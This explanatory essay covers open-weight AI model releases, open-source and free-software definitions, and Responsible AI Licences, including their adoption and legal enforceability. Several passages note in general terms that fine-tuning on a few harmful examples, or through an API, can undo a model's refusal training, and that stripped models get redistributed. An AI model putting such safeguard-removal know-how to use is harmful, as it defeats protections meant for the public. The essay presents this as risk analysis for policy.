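# Use restrictions, withheld weights and the definition of open-source AI

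## What can be released with an AI model, and where can a restriction sit?

An AI model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a question or a photograph, and produces an output, such as an answer or a caption. Most current models learn to do this from data, not from rules written by a programmer. This learning is called training, and it is expensive. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI and its risks, puts the cost of a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer must then decide how much of the result to share, and on what terms.

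Since 1998, "open source" has meant code that anyone may read, change and pass on, with no limit on who uses it or for what purpose. People later applied the term to AI, where it fits badly, as the OECD's *AI Openness* (2025), a primer for governments, explains. Some developers call a model open source because people can download it, although the licence prohibits certain uses. Others don't offer their models for download, out of concern about competitors and misuse. People tend to argue about both practices as "open versus closed", which hides how different they are.

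### What a developer can hand over

The weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, matter most. According to the newsletter article *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, a large model has hundreds of billions of them, and the files can run to several hundred gigabytes. Nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads code, but anyone who has them and a powerful enough computer can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new examples to change its behaviour. People fine-tune models to handle a minority language or write up medical notes, and the same technique can undo the training that makes a model refuse criminal requests. In common usage, a model whose weights anyone can download is an open-weight model, whatever its licence terms.

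Deployment code, also called inference code, is the software that loads the weights and runs inputs through them. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss. It put the weights on the model-hosting site Hugging Face and sample deployment code on the code-sharing site GitHub. Withholding that code would have restrained few people, because anyone who has the weights and knows the model's architecture (how the weights fit together) can write a substitute. The OECD notes that a chatbot can write one too.

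Training code prepares the data and uses it to produce the weights. Anyone with the code, the data and enough computing power could train an equivalent model, but few organisations can afford the computing power. If a developer publishes the training code but withholds the weights, researchers can study the code, but almost nobody can use it to produce a working model.

The training data is the text, images and other material the model learned from. It isn't needed to run the model, but it helps people check or rebuild it. A person with the data can look for bias and find out whether it includes copyrighted work or questions from a standard test, which could explain an unusually high score on that test. Developers often withhold the data. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) gives intellectual property, consent and privacy as possible reasons.

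Developers can also release documentation. A model card describes what a model is for, how it scored on tests and what risks the developer knows of. A data card summarises the training data without containing it. A technical report explains how the model performs and how to use it, though not necessarily in enough detail for someone to rebuild it. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Haddad and colleagues, 2024) divides a model release more finely, into 17 components, including the weights a developer saves partway through training.

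In May 2026, the digital ministers of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, set out a shared vocabulary for AI openness. They listed five elements that determine how open a model is. Four are things a person can download: weights, deployment code, training code and training data. The fifth is use restrictions, which are terms in a licence.

### Licence, access and safeguard

A licence sets out what a recipient may do with a model. Access controls determine who receives it. A technical safeguard limits what the model will do when someone asks.

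A developer that does not want its model to help people write malicious software could publish the weights under a licence that bans that use. A user who ignores the ban may face a lawsuit if the developer finds out, but the model will work just as well for that user. The developer could instead send the weights only to security firms it has checked. Or it could train the model to refuse such requests and add a filter to block those the model might still answer.

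Refusal training is part of the weights and is released with them, but the filter stays on the developer's servers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* warns that some businesses will have to build extra protections to match the ones around OpenAI's own products. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, that only the safety training continues to apply after release, and that a small number of harmful training examples can undo it. They are more hopeful about leaving hazardous material out of the training data, since nobody can reactivate what a model never learned. Even then, a user can supply the missing information with the request.

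A release can have any combination of these limits. The gpt-oss models have an open-source licence and no gate on the download, but they were trained to refuse some requests. BLOOM, a language model from the BigScience research community, was released with its data and code, but its licence restricts use.

Developers commonly release model weights under Apache 2.0 or MIT, which are software licences. White and colleagues argue that weights are data and should be released under a data licence. In 2024, they called the existing practice an untested legal grey area.

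The cost of computing can prevent people from modifying a model even when its licence allows them to. *When Openness Fails* (Paris and Rismani, 2025) describes weights released under such a licence that take more computing power to fine-tune than most people can get. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) similarly points out that knowing what was released, and to whom, is not enough to tell who has the resources and skill to use it.

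### From a hosted service to a full release

Solaiman's 2023 paper arranged the options on a gradient from fully closed to fully open. With a separate row for gated downloads, and with the developer's remaining powers alongside, it looks roughly like this. (An API, or application programming interface, is a channel through which other software sends requests to a model.)

| Form of release | What outsiders get | What the developer can still do |
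|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most an announcement | Everything |
| Hosted service | A website or app that passes requests to the model | Monitor requests, block users, change or withdraw the model |
| API | Requests from their own software, sometimes fine-tuning on the developer's servers | The same, and cap the number of requests |
| Gated download | Weights, for applicants the developer approves | Turn down applicants, but not see use or reliably stop copying |
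| Open download | Weights, usually with deployment code, for anyone | Publish a newer version, ask websites to take copies down |
| Full release | Weights, code, training data and documentation, for anyone | The same as for an open download |

Control drops most between the API and the gated download, when the weights leave the developer's servers. But Tse and colleagues note that even with a hosted model, providers see only a small part of what customers do, and that fine-tuning through an API can override the model's safeguards.

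When a developer gates access to a model's weights, an approved recipient can still pass the files to a colleague, and the developer cannot fully monitor that. Solaiman calls gating downloads unreliable as a technical mechanism but still a useful barrier, because it makes the model harder to share.

Developers can also move along the gradient over time. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in four sizes over nine months while it studied possible harms. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted version, but the weights leaked 12 days later. More recently, Z.AI staged the release of its model GLM-5.3, citing dual-use risks (the same abilities serve defenders and attackers). According to an account it co-wrote with Concordia AI, vetted security partners tested the model in controlled settings, then Z.AI widened access and offered an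 API, and finally it released the full weights.

Models near the top of the gradient are hard to rank because a developer can release every component and still restrict use through the licence. Solaiman discusses BLOOM as a fully open system because all its components could be downloaded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* places it one level lower because its licence contains restrictions.

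### Why nobody can recall published weights

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot take them back once others have downloaded them. It can delete its own copy and ask Hugging Face or GitHub to do the same. Removal is a real obstacle for casual users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but it does not affect copies that people have saved or uploaded elsewhere. OpenAI acknowledges that if attackers fine-tune its gpt-oss models for harm, it cannot add protections or revoke access.

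Flaws are also harder to fix once a model's weights are released. If a hosted model has a flaw, the host can fix it once for everybody. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but each user decides whether to install it, and anyone exploiting the flaw will keep the old one.

Removing safeguards takes some skill, but Tse and colleagues point out that once a professional team has stripped them and uploaded the result, people without that skill can download and run it. Researchers are trying to put identifying marks in weights so that investigators could trace altered copies to their source. Making the marks survive modification is still an open problem.

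The permanence attracts many users. A company that builds on a hosted model has to rework its product when the provider retires the model, but one that runs downloaded weights on its own machines can keep using them for as long as it likes. It can also keep its confidential data on the premises.

### Capability uplift and capability thresholds

Because publication is permanent, it makes sense to test a model for dangerous abilities beforehand. The main quantity to measure is capability uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with a model than without it. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose dividing the performance of people who have the model by that of people who have only ordinary tools, such as a search engine. If 10 of 100 novices using only web searches complete a harmless laboratory exercise that resembles a dangerous one, and 30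 of another 100 complete it with the model's help, the uplift ratio is 30 divided by 10, or 3. A ratio of 1 would mean the model made no difference. If nobody succeeded without the model but some people succeeded with it, the ratio would be infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the model has given people an ability they did not have at all.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards or withhold release. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a High capability as one that "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and a Critical capability as one that could introduce new pathways. Under *Preparedness Framework v2*, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during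 development. Other thresholds are vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults one company for setting its threshold at "material uplift" without a figure for what counts as material.

Tse and colleagues argue that a threshold should be lower for open weights than for a hosted model. Evaluators can judge a hosted model with its filters and monitoring in place, but they need to judge published weights by what a well-resourced attacker could make the model do after fine-tuning.

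### What to call a model, and whether to release it

How a developer may fairly label a model depends on which components are released and what the licence allows. In principle, this can be decided using a definition of open source, or a set of labels like the G7's, without testing what the model can do.

Whether a developer should release a model's weights is a separate question from whether the release should be called open source. It depends on what the weights would let people do that they could not do already, and on how much good public access would bring. If a small translation model has a licence that bans commercial use, people may dispute whether it is open source, but there is hardly any question about whether to release it. The main question about a model that gives novices real help towards a biological weapon is whether to release it at all, and offering every file under the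 most permissive licence would not make the release any safer.

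## Why do open-source definitions forbid limits on use?

The rule that a licence may not limit what people do with software is older than the term "open source". It comes from the free software movement, which the programmer Richard Stallman began in 1983 when he announced GNU, a project to build an operating system that its users would control. In 1985 he founded the Free Software Foundation, a nonprofit that publishes the movement's definition of free software and several widely used licences. "Free" here refers to liberty, so a free program may still cost money.

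### From free software to open-source AI

The Free Software Foundation's *What is Free Software?* lists four freedoms: to run a program for any purpose, to study and change it, to pass on copies, and to pass on changed versions. They are numbered from zero because the list had only three freedoms around 1990 and omitted the freedom to run the program. When the foundation noticed the omission, it decided that this freedom was more basic than the others and put it first, as freedom 0.

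Freedom 0 lets any person or organisation, including a business, run a program on any computer for any kind of job, without having to contact the developer. The Free Software Foundation applies this strictly, even to licences with sympathetic aims. Its *Various Licenses and Comments about Them* rejects the Hippocratic License, which restricts the jobs people may use software for, and the Anti-Capitalist Software License, which grants the freedoms only to certain kinds of organisation.

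Users must still obey the law, whatever a licence permits. In *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, Stallman gives the example of someone who uses a free program to commit fraud, which is still a crime. The foundation lets a licence mention export controls but not make obeying them a condition of use, because that condition would bind people in countries where the controls don't apply.

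In 1998, people who liked the practical results of free software, but not the moral demand behind it, began to call it "open source". In *The FOSS Force Interview With Richard Stallman* (Hall, 2026), Stallman describes the new term as a brand for an "apolitical stance". The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit founded that year, adapted its Open Source Definition from the guidelines of Debian, a volunteer-run operating system. Clause 5 bars a licence from discriminating against any person or group, so a licence could not exclude soldiers. Clause 6 bars it from restricting use in any field of endeavour, and gives business and genetic research as examples, so a licence could not ban weapons research either.

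The Open Source Initiative released version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) in October 2024. It requires that people be free to use an AI system "for any purpose and without having to ask for permission", and to study, modify and share it. A footnote traces these freedoms to the Free Software Definition. The same requirements apply to a complete system and to its parts, so a developer can't call the weights open source while restricting what people do with them. The OSAID also requires code and a detailed description of the training data. But Pamela Chestek, a member of the initiative's board, thought that a commercial restriction alone would disqualify a system, without any need to look at the data.

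The initiative has not replaced that version, and the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* still presents it as the first stable release. Chestek made her remark at a public question session the day after the launch. *OSI board AMA at All Things Open* (Brockmeier, 2024) reports that another board member there called the definition stable but "not permanent". Chestek expected the implementation to change and the principles to stay. If she is right, a future version is more likely to change the rules on data than the freedom to use.

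### What users must not have to ask for

A list of banned uses conflicts with "any purpose". The words about permission also exclude gated access. If a developer asks everyone who wants its weights for a name, an employer and an intended use, and then chooses among the applicants, those people are asking for permission, even if the licence on the files contains no restrictions. The OSAID covers this case because it requires a developer to make the system available "under terms and in a way" that grants the freedoms, so a permissive licence isn't enough on its own.

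The Free Software Definition is less clear about gated access. Anyone who obtains a copy must have the freedoms, but a developer doesn't have to supply a copy to everyone who asks. In principle, a developer could vet the first recipients of a program, as long as they could then give it to anybody. This vetting would not limit access for long unless the developer also forbade recipients to share the files, which would deny them the freedom to pass on copies.

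Developers can still build refusals into an open-source model, but they cannot require users to keep them. The Free Software Foundation accepts code that arbitrarily rejects some inputs, or even fails every time, because users are free to run it, remove the part they dislike and share the result. By the same reasoning, a model trained to refuse requests for malicious software can be open source, provided that users may train the refusals away. The OSAID specifically includes the freedom to change a system's output.

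### Why copyleft and attribution are allowed

Open-source licences do contain conditions, some of them demanding. The best known is copyleft, the rule that anyone who passes on a program must give recipients the same freedoms. Under the GNU General Public License (GPL), the foundation's main copyleft licence, a company that distributes a modified version must supply the source code and use the same licence. The OSAID allows an equivalent condition for AI systems. Licences may also require people to credit earlier authors or rename modified versions.

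Most of these duties begin when somebody distributes the software, and none depends on what the software is used for. A person who modifies a GPL program and keeps it private has no obligation to anyone. The foundation allows a licence to require anyone who has distributed a modified version to send a copy to an earlier developer who asks for it, but not to require that every published version go to one particular developer. A licence may also require people to release the source code of versions they put into public use, but not of versions an organisation uses privately.

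Attribution requirements can also become restrictions. In 2026 the head of OnlyOffice, a suite of office programs, claimed that Euro-Office, a modified version, violated the GNU Affero General Public License, a copyleft licence that also covers software people use over a network. Tux Machines' *You cannot use the GNU (A)GPL to take software freedom away* (2026) reports that Krzysztof Siewicz of the Free Software Foundation concluded that OnlyOffice had added restrictions incompatible with the licence, and that recipients could remove them. The Software Freedom Conservancy's *AGPLv3§7¶4 Empowers Users to Thwart Badgeware* (2026) links the relevant clause to "badgeware", software that people may redistribute but whose built-in advertising they cannot remove.

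The lawyer Kyle E. Mitchell thinks the distinction between conditions and restrictions is a word game. He argues in *This Mess We're In* that requiring people to share their code if they distribute it amounts to prohibiting distribution without sharing. The GPL's author had ethical motives, and the licence was meant to put companies that sell closed software at a disadvantage. In his view, clauses 5 and 6 are vague, and the open-source movement applies them to every licence except the GPL and others like it.

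He is right that copyleft is not neutral in its motive or its effects. But an arms manufacturer or a surveillance company can comply with the GPL by publishing its code and still carry on its business. If a licence bans surveillance, the surveillance company can comply only by giving up surveillance. "No discrimination" is a poor name for this difference, since copyleft does place a special burden on closed-software companies.

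### Many authors, many lists

Stallman's most practical argument for freedom 0 is that restrictions accumulate. A modern operating system contains hundreds of components by different authors. If authors could ban uses they disapproved of, one might exclude the military, another animal experiments and another meat processing. People could then use the complete system only for jobs that every author permitted, and they would have to read all the licences to find out which those were. Stallman expects that most users would give up and buy proprietary software.

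Thierry Carrez, another member of the initiative's board, gave a similar account at the question session that Brockmeier reported on. He said that in the 1990s developers had to check the licence of every piece of code before they used it. A shared definition saves them this work, because a licence that meets it gives them permissions they already know. This is plausible, though the board members drew on experience and offered no measurements.

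The argument is weaker when a project has few authors. The Gradient's *Machine Learning, Ethics, and Open Source Licensing (Part II/II)* accepts it for very large collaborations such as Linux, but points out that one or a few people do most of the work on many open-source projects. The same is often true of AI models, since a single company or laboratory usually trains the original model. The problem returns when others build on that model. For example, a hospital might use a medical model that a university made from a company's general model, and the university and the company might each have added their own terms.

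Supporters of restrictions recognise the difficulty. McDuff, Contractor and colleagues (2024) promote Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), which list forbidden uses and apply the same list to later users. They want the licences standardised, because many different versions could confuse people, but with room for extra restrictions in fields such as medicine. If everybody used one list, most of the problem Stallman describes would go away, but developers would have to accept a list they didn't write, even if they strongly objected to some of its bans and omissions.

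### The JSON licence

JSON is a text format that programs use to exchange data. Its creator, Douglas Crockford, released the original software for it under a short permissive licence, to which he added the sentence "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil" without defining "Good" or "Evil".

The Free Software Foundation treats the sentence as a restriction on use and classes the licence as nonfree. It admits that the restriction may be unenforceable but says "we cannot presume that". The restriction also affects people who intend no evil, because every nonfree licence is incompatible with the GPL. A programmer who built Crockford's code into a GPL program could not lawfully distribute the combination, but could have done so without the extra sentence.

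In 2016 the Apache Software Foundation, which had previously let its projects include the code, banned the licence, and projects that relied on the code had to replace it. The developers of the programming language PHP replaced their JSON software in version 7, partly because Linux distributors would not accept the licence. Crockford has told audiences that IBM asked to use another of his programs, which had the same clause. IBM's lawyers didn't expect the company to do evil but could not vouch for its customers, so he gave IBM permission to use the program for evil.

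A vague clause deters companies like IBM, whose lawyers read licences, but someone with bad intentions could download the code and ignore the clause. Matthew Garrett, a programmer who blogs as mjg59 (2019), writes that without a clear meaning for "Good" and "Evil" it is hard to tell whether the clause achieved its aims. Stallman calls use restrictions ineffective, yet he fears that they could wreck the free software community. Both can be true if the restrictions deter careful users but not dangerous ones.

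The JSON licence is an extreme example, and better drafting would avoid part of the trouble. A company can more easily tell whether it is breaking a ban on a named crime than a ban on evil. But even a licence written specifically to prevent misuse of AI models can be unclear. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, Mitchell (2023) examined one such licence and wondered whether its drafters had wanted to pursue unethical users or mainly to express concern.

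### Who decides what counts as harm?

Even when a restriction is clear, someone has to choose what it forbids. Stallman lists activities that somebody might want to ban, including medical experiments on animals, research with embryonic stem cells and drawings of Mohammad. He thinks all of these are legitimate. He also opposes a ban on military use, because he isn't a pacifist and has supported efforts to persuade armies to adopt free software. He says his point is that readers may disagree with him on any of this.

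A licence could avoid disputes like the one over meat processing by forbidding only uses that almost everyone condemns, such as torture. Stallman's separate objection to this is that enforcing a licence requires a court, and courts belong to the state. A government that tortures people will ignore the licence, and its courts will find a reason to dismiss the case. A term against fraud would add nothing, because fraud is already a crime.

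Much harmful conduct falls between these two examples, because it is legal in some places, or illegal but of little interest to prosecutors. If a private company used a program to monitor its workers in a country with weak privacy law, a licence term might give the program's author grounds to sue when no public official would act. Stallman doubts that the author would win. Free software licences rest on copyright, which governs copying, and he thinks a term about how people run a program stretches copyright law. He compares it to a book with conditions on how readers may use the information in it. The Free Software Foundation acknowledges that a licence drafted as a contract can impose more conditions.

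The foundation does not believe that private licences are useless in general either, since it relies on them to enforce copyleft. Its stronger argument is about legitimacy. A legislature that bans a use of software answers to voters and can amend the ban when circumstances change, whereas a programmer who bans the same use answers to nobody, and the ban applies worldwide. Stallman compares such a programmer to a pen maker who sells pens with conditions on what buyers may write.

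That is a good reason to prefer public law where lawmakers have acted, but it is less persuasive for a new technology they have hardly begun to regulate.

### The Free Software Foundation's statement on RAIL

In April 2026 the foundation applied its rule to AI by adding the RAIL licences to its list of nonfree licences. In a statement quoted in Tux Machines' *Licensing / Legal* (2026), the foundation called them "unethical" and urged people not to use them. It said it doesn't try to list every nonfree licence, but added these because it kept receiving questions about them and objected to their promoters marketing them as an ethical solution for machine learning.

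The foundation said people were asking about RAIL even though the licences had "not gained much popularity". That is doubtful, at least on Hugging Face, where *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025), a study of the licences on about 1.7 million models, found continued large-scale adoption of RAIL licences. The study counted the licences developers had chosen, so it doesn't measure how many users the terms deterred.

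The statement contains two arguments. One is that any use restriction makes a program nonfree, and that denying people their freedom is unethical. The first part follows directly from freedom 0. The second part follows only for someone who already believes, as the foundation does, that nonfree software is wrong in itself. Researchers who think some restrictions protect people from harm get no new reason from this argument to change their minds.

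The other argument concerns disclosure. In a passage in Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*, the foundation complains that RAIL do not require developers to release the training inputs and settings, the trained model or the source code. Users need these to control their own computing, so a developer could adopt a licence with "responsible" in its name and still keep users dependent. This is a fair criticism of the marketing, but permissive licences such as MIT don't require developers to release those things either, and the foundation accepts them as free software licences.

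Instead of use restrictions, the foundation recommends strong copyleft licences, transferring copyrights to organisations that can enforce copyleft, and government and community support for software that respects users' freedom. These measures would give users more control over their software but do little to stop a user who wants to harm others.

### The case for ethical source

The ethical-source movement, in which the programmer Coraline Ada Ehmke is a leading figure, responds to that last problem. Its licences resemble open-source ones in most respects but forbid unethical uses. The Turing Way's *‘Ethical Source’* describes their adoption as relatively limited so far.

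Garrett states the case for limiting use well, although he writes as someone thinking through the problem. Copyleft stops your neighbour from denying other people the freedom to share code, but not from using the code to deny them freedoms unrelated to software. Governments use technology for mass surveillance, detention and even genocide, and an author may reasonably be appalled at helping them. On this view, calling a licence neutral does not change who benefits from it, and permitting every use is itself a moral choice because the author can foresee some of those uses.

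This is awkward for those who promoted open source as an apolitical idea. Stallman never claimed to be neutral, so he needs a different answer, which the Free Software Foundation gives in *Freedom or Power?*. It defines freedom as making decisions that mainly affect oneself, and power as making decisions that affect others more. The foundation therefore considers choosing any licence one likes for one's own program a form of power rather than a freedom, because the choice mostly affects the users.

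The same test also applies to users. When a police force runs face-recognition software on a crowd, its decision mainly affects the people in the crowd, so by the foundation's account the police are exercising power. Freedom 0 then rules out any condition the software's author might have set to limit that power. The foundation can reply that the law should restrain the police, which is a sound answer where the law does so. Under an abusive government the law may not restrain them, but a licence probably won't either, for the reasons Stallman gives about torture.

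An author may still want to restrict use so that she takes no part in a purpose she finds abhorrent. She can refuse to license her software for it without expecting to prevent it, just as a printer may refuse to print a pamphlet that the shop next door will print. Stallman allows that programmers can follow their conscience in deciding which features to write, and need not build anything they think will mainly serve bad ends. This is little help to someone who writes a general-purpose program or builds a general-purpose AI model, because its good and bad uses depend on the same abilities.

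There is also a practical argument for restricting use. Responsible AI Licenses, the initiative behind RAIL, warns that releasing a model means giving up control over how people apply it, and that this dilemma can hinder the spread of scientific research. If some researchers would otherwise publish nothing, a restricted release gives the public more than it would have had. But this is a reason to allow restricted releases, and the definitions already allow them as long as they are not called "open source".

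Draft 0.0.5 of the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) had a section headed "Out of scope issues". In it, the Open Source Initiative said the definition did not cover how to develop or deploy AI that is "ethical, trustworthy or responsible". The initiative supported work on those questions, including appropriate government regulation, "as a separate conversation". Version 1.0 omits this section but does not contradict it.

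A system can therefore meet every requirement of the OSAID and still be one that nobody should have released. The Open Source Initiative can tell a developer who restricts use that the model is not open source, but it cannot use the definition to argue that the restriction was wrong. The Free Software Foundation does consider such restrictions wrong, because it regards every nonfree program as unethical, whatever its developer was trying to prevent.

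## Do licences that ban harmful uses prevent them?

Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) were meant to give developers an option between publishing a model without limits and keeping it to themselves. The RAIL initiative began in 2019, the year OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2 for several months. OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, only through an API. Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, called licensing "less extreme" than limited releases of this kind. With a licence, a developer could share its work widely and forbid only the uses it objected to. Contractor and colleagues expected legislation to come slowly and wanted licences to work alongside it.

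McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary*, interviewed four developers who had chosen licences that ban harmful uses. The developers often described a tension between wanting to release a model and worrying about what people would do with it. One said that writing licence terms was "not our expertise" and would have taken resources the team didn't have. Adopting a ready-made licence takes almost none of that work, but it is harder to establish how much protection the licence gives.

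### How a RAIL licence works

BigScience (2022) adapted the licence of its language model BLOOM into one that other developers could use, the Open RAIL-M License. The M stands for "model", and "Open" means that the licence has no restrictions apart from its list of banned uses. For example, it doesn't limit the model to research.

The licence first grants rights much like those in a permissive software licence. Anyone may copy, modify and distribute the model worldwide, free of charge, as long as they keep to the terms.

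An attachment lists 13 banned uses, including harassing people, impersonating them without their consent, publishing machine-generated text without disclosing its origin, and predicting whether someone will commit a crime.

Anyone who passes the model on must include the same bans in their own agreement with the recipient, but can choose different terms for everything else. The duty also covers modified versions, hosted services, and new models trained on the first model's outputs to behave similarly. RAIL takes this method from copyleft, but uses it to pass on prohibitions instead of freedoms. Some RAIL licences are a little looser. The StarCoder licence, reproduced in AboutCode's licence database, lets distributors substitute "similar" restrictions that serve the same purpose.

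The remedy for a breach is the least developed part of these licences. Contractor and colleagues wrote a sample licence that would let the developer end the agreement, disable the software through instructions built into it, and make the user destroy every copy and certify in writing that they had done so. BigScience's licence has no general clause that ends a user's rights for misuse. It reserves a right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", but a developer cannot reach a file on a stranger's computer. The developer would have to sue for breach of contract or copyright infringement. If the developer wins, McDuff and colleagues explain, the court can order the user to stop, award damages, or both.

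Suppose a start-up fine-tunes a RAIL-licensed image generator and offers it on a website, and a customer uses it to make a fake video of a neighbour. The start-up should have banned this in its own terms, and it can close the customer's account. If the customer had downloaded the weights instead, there would be no account to close, and somebody would have to find and sue them.

### What the lists leave out

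McDuff and colleagues sorted 77 clauses from popular licences into 22 kinds. Almost all the licences banned discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. Only two banned building military or nuclear weapons, and only two banned malicious software.

BigScience's list of banned uses doesn't name biological attacks, so someone who used a model under its licence to prepare one would breach it mainly through the general ban on unlawful use. That breach would give the licensor a private claim against someone who was already committing a very serious crime. The list makes more difference to conduct that is legal in many places, such as automated decisions about a person's legal rights or software that helps officials judge asylum claims.

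Bans on harmful uses also restrict useful work. BigScience's licence bans medical advice and the interpretation of medical results, even when a doctor checks the output. Later licences allow medical use under professional supervision. When yjernite invited comments on BigScience's behalf in *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a researcher in linguistic steganography objected to the rule that users must disclose machine-generated text, saying it affected the entire field. Linguistic steganography hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and a disclosure label makes the text less useful for that purpose.

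### How many developers use them

The licences spread quickly on Hugging Face. McDuff and colleagues counted them up to January 2024, and many of the same researchers returned to the subject a year later in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025). The last count in the table is an estimate based on the percentage they gave.

| Date | Models with RAIL licences | Share of models that had a licence |
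|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24.0% |
| 2025 | Roughly 78,000 | 12.1% |

By January 2024, only the Apache licence was more common than RAIL. But the figure of 41,700 partly reflects how many people built on a few popular models, rather than separate decisions to choose the licence. The largest group of RAIL models turned text into images, which McDuff and colleagues attribute to the licence on Stable Diffusion. Anyone who modified Stable Diffusion and uploaded the result had to keep the restrictions. When McDuff and colleagues ranked licences by downloads instead, RAIL fell to fourth.

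In the 2025 paper, the number of models with RAIL licences rose but their share halved, even though any licence with use restrictions was counted as RAIL. The paper nevertheless describes adoption as increasing. Open-source licences covered 61.5% of the models that had a licence.

The same paper studied a website where developers could build their own RAIL licence from 10 compulsory clauses and 15 optional ones. People created 308 licences in 14 months, most often choosing the research-only version. About a quarter of the licences included the optional ban on deceiving people, while 13% or 14% included the optional clauses about death and bodily harm. The researchers suspect that people find it hard to imagine a text generator injuring anyone.

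A more recent count, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), covers only the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. It found that 61.4% had permissive licences and 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy.

### Does anyone own the weights?

A copyright licence gives permission to do something that copyright would otherwise forbid. If copyright doesn't cover a model's weights, nobody needs that permission, and the licence's conditions lose most of their legal force.

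Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, think copyright probably doesn't protect model weights in the United States, because a court could see them as purely functional instructions for turning inputs into outputs. They compare a developer's restrictions to a dictionary publisher telling readers how they may use the words they looked up. Chae and colleagues also doubt that weights qualify, because copyright requires a human author and a training process produces the numbers. They add that no court has settled the matter.

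*Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) argues that weights may also qualify for the sui generis right in European law, which protects investment in a database even where the contents aren't original. But the paper treats the weights as a copy of the training data, or as a work derived from it. On that view, the writers and artists whose work the model was trained on could have a claim to the weights too.

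Without copyright, a developer can still rely on contract, but a contract needs agreement. Chae and colleagues point out that American courts are sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, if the user had no real notice of them. Many developers don't provide a link at all. Alibaba publishes its Qwen models mostly under Apache 2.0 and has a separate usage policy, which the Qwen model pages don't mention. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights without usage limits, so a user accused of breaking the policy could point to the licence.

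A licence is harder to enforce against someone who gets a copy from a third party. For example, a user who agreed to a laboratory's RAIL licence might upload the model to another site without the terms, and a stranger might download it there. The laboratory can sue the user. If copyright covers the weights, it can also sue the stranger for copying them without permission. If copyright doesn't cover them, the stranger has broken no promise, because they never agreed to the terms. Henderson and Lemley make the same point about a model's outputs, arguing that terms of service can bind at most the people who dealt with the company.

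Even when everyone passes the terms on properly, it isn't clear who may enforce them. BigScience requires distributors to include the bans as an "enforceable provision". Mitchell asks who could enforce it if another company improved BigScience's model and a customer of that company used it to harass him. He could make a case for the company, BigScience or himself. The Software Freedom Conservancy raised a similar question when it sued the television maker Vizio over code under the GPL. The Conservancy argued that buying the televisions was enough to let it enforce the licence, even though it hadn't written the code.

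### Would a court throw out a vague ban?

Many of the bans use words whose meaning is open to dispute. BigScience forbids any use that has the effect of "harming individuals or groups" because of their social behaviour or personality, and an ordinary credit check might do that. Kate Downing, who writes about open-source licensing, argued that the vagueness of some RAIL restrictions would probably make them unenforceable. She set that problem aside and proposed fixes for the gaps in who can enforce the licence.

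Mitchell, in *Where is the rule that makes vague license rules legal no-ops?*, replied that American contract law has no such rule. Courts do strike down vague criminal laws, because people can't opt out of them and need to know what will send them to prison. But when a private agreement is vague, the judge usually works out what the disputed words mean from dictionaries, the surrounding text and evidence about the deal. As a last resort, the judge may read them against whoever wrote them. In the rare case where an agreement is so unclear that the two sides can't be said to have made a deal, the court discards all of it, including the permission to use the work.

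Mitchell also points out that the companies worth suing either obey licences with vague terms or avoid the work they cover. If the terms had no legal effect, these companies could ignore them. His best example is IBM, which asked for permission to do evil under the JSON licence.

He has the stronger argument about contract law. If a company hopes a judge will delete an awkward clause, the judge could well interpret it instead. But part of his threat depends on copyright, because losing the entire licence harms users only if they needed one, and they may not need one for model weights. IBM's caution doesn't settle the question either, since its lawyers' fears don't establish what a court would have decided.

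### Who would notice, and who would sue?

Contractor and colleagues advise anyone who writes a use restriction to consider how they would detect a breach. An unlicensed photograph online is fairly easy to spot, but unlicensed use of spelling-correction software is much harder to detect. A downloaded model is more like the spelling software. Developers could demand audits or regular reports, as Contractor and colleagues suggest for hard cases, but they usually don't know who has the files.

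*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* describes the tools for tracking compliance as "severely lacking". Software can scan a company's code and find a RAIL-licensed model, but it may not show whether the company is using the model to translate menus or to profile migrants. The researchers suggest putting identifying marks in models and their outputs, and creating a public forum for reporting violations, but both would help most after the harm had become visible.

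Harmful use is sometimes visible from the start. The licences on open image generators such as Stable Diffusion almost all have terms that would forbid sexual images of real people without their consent, and people have made such images in large numbers. Henderson and Lemley call these perfect test cases. Yet by December 2024, no developer had sued for damages or a court order to stop, though some had suspended accounts on their own platforms. Henderson and Lemley think the weakness of the legal claim is a more likely reason than cost, since several of the developers are among the largest companies in the world, and they expect that some lawyers would take the worst cases for free. In May 2025, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* still described the clauses as untested in court.

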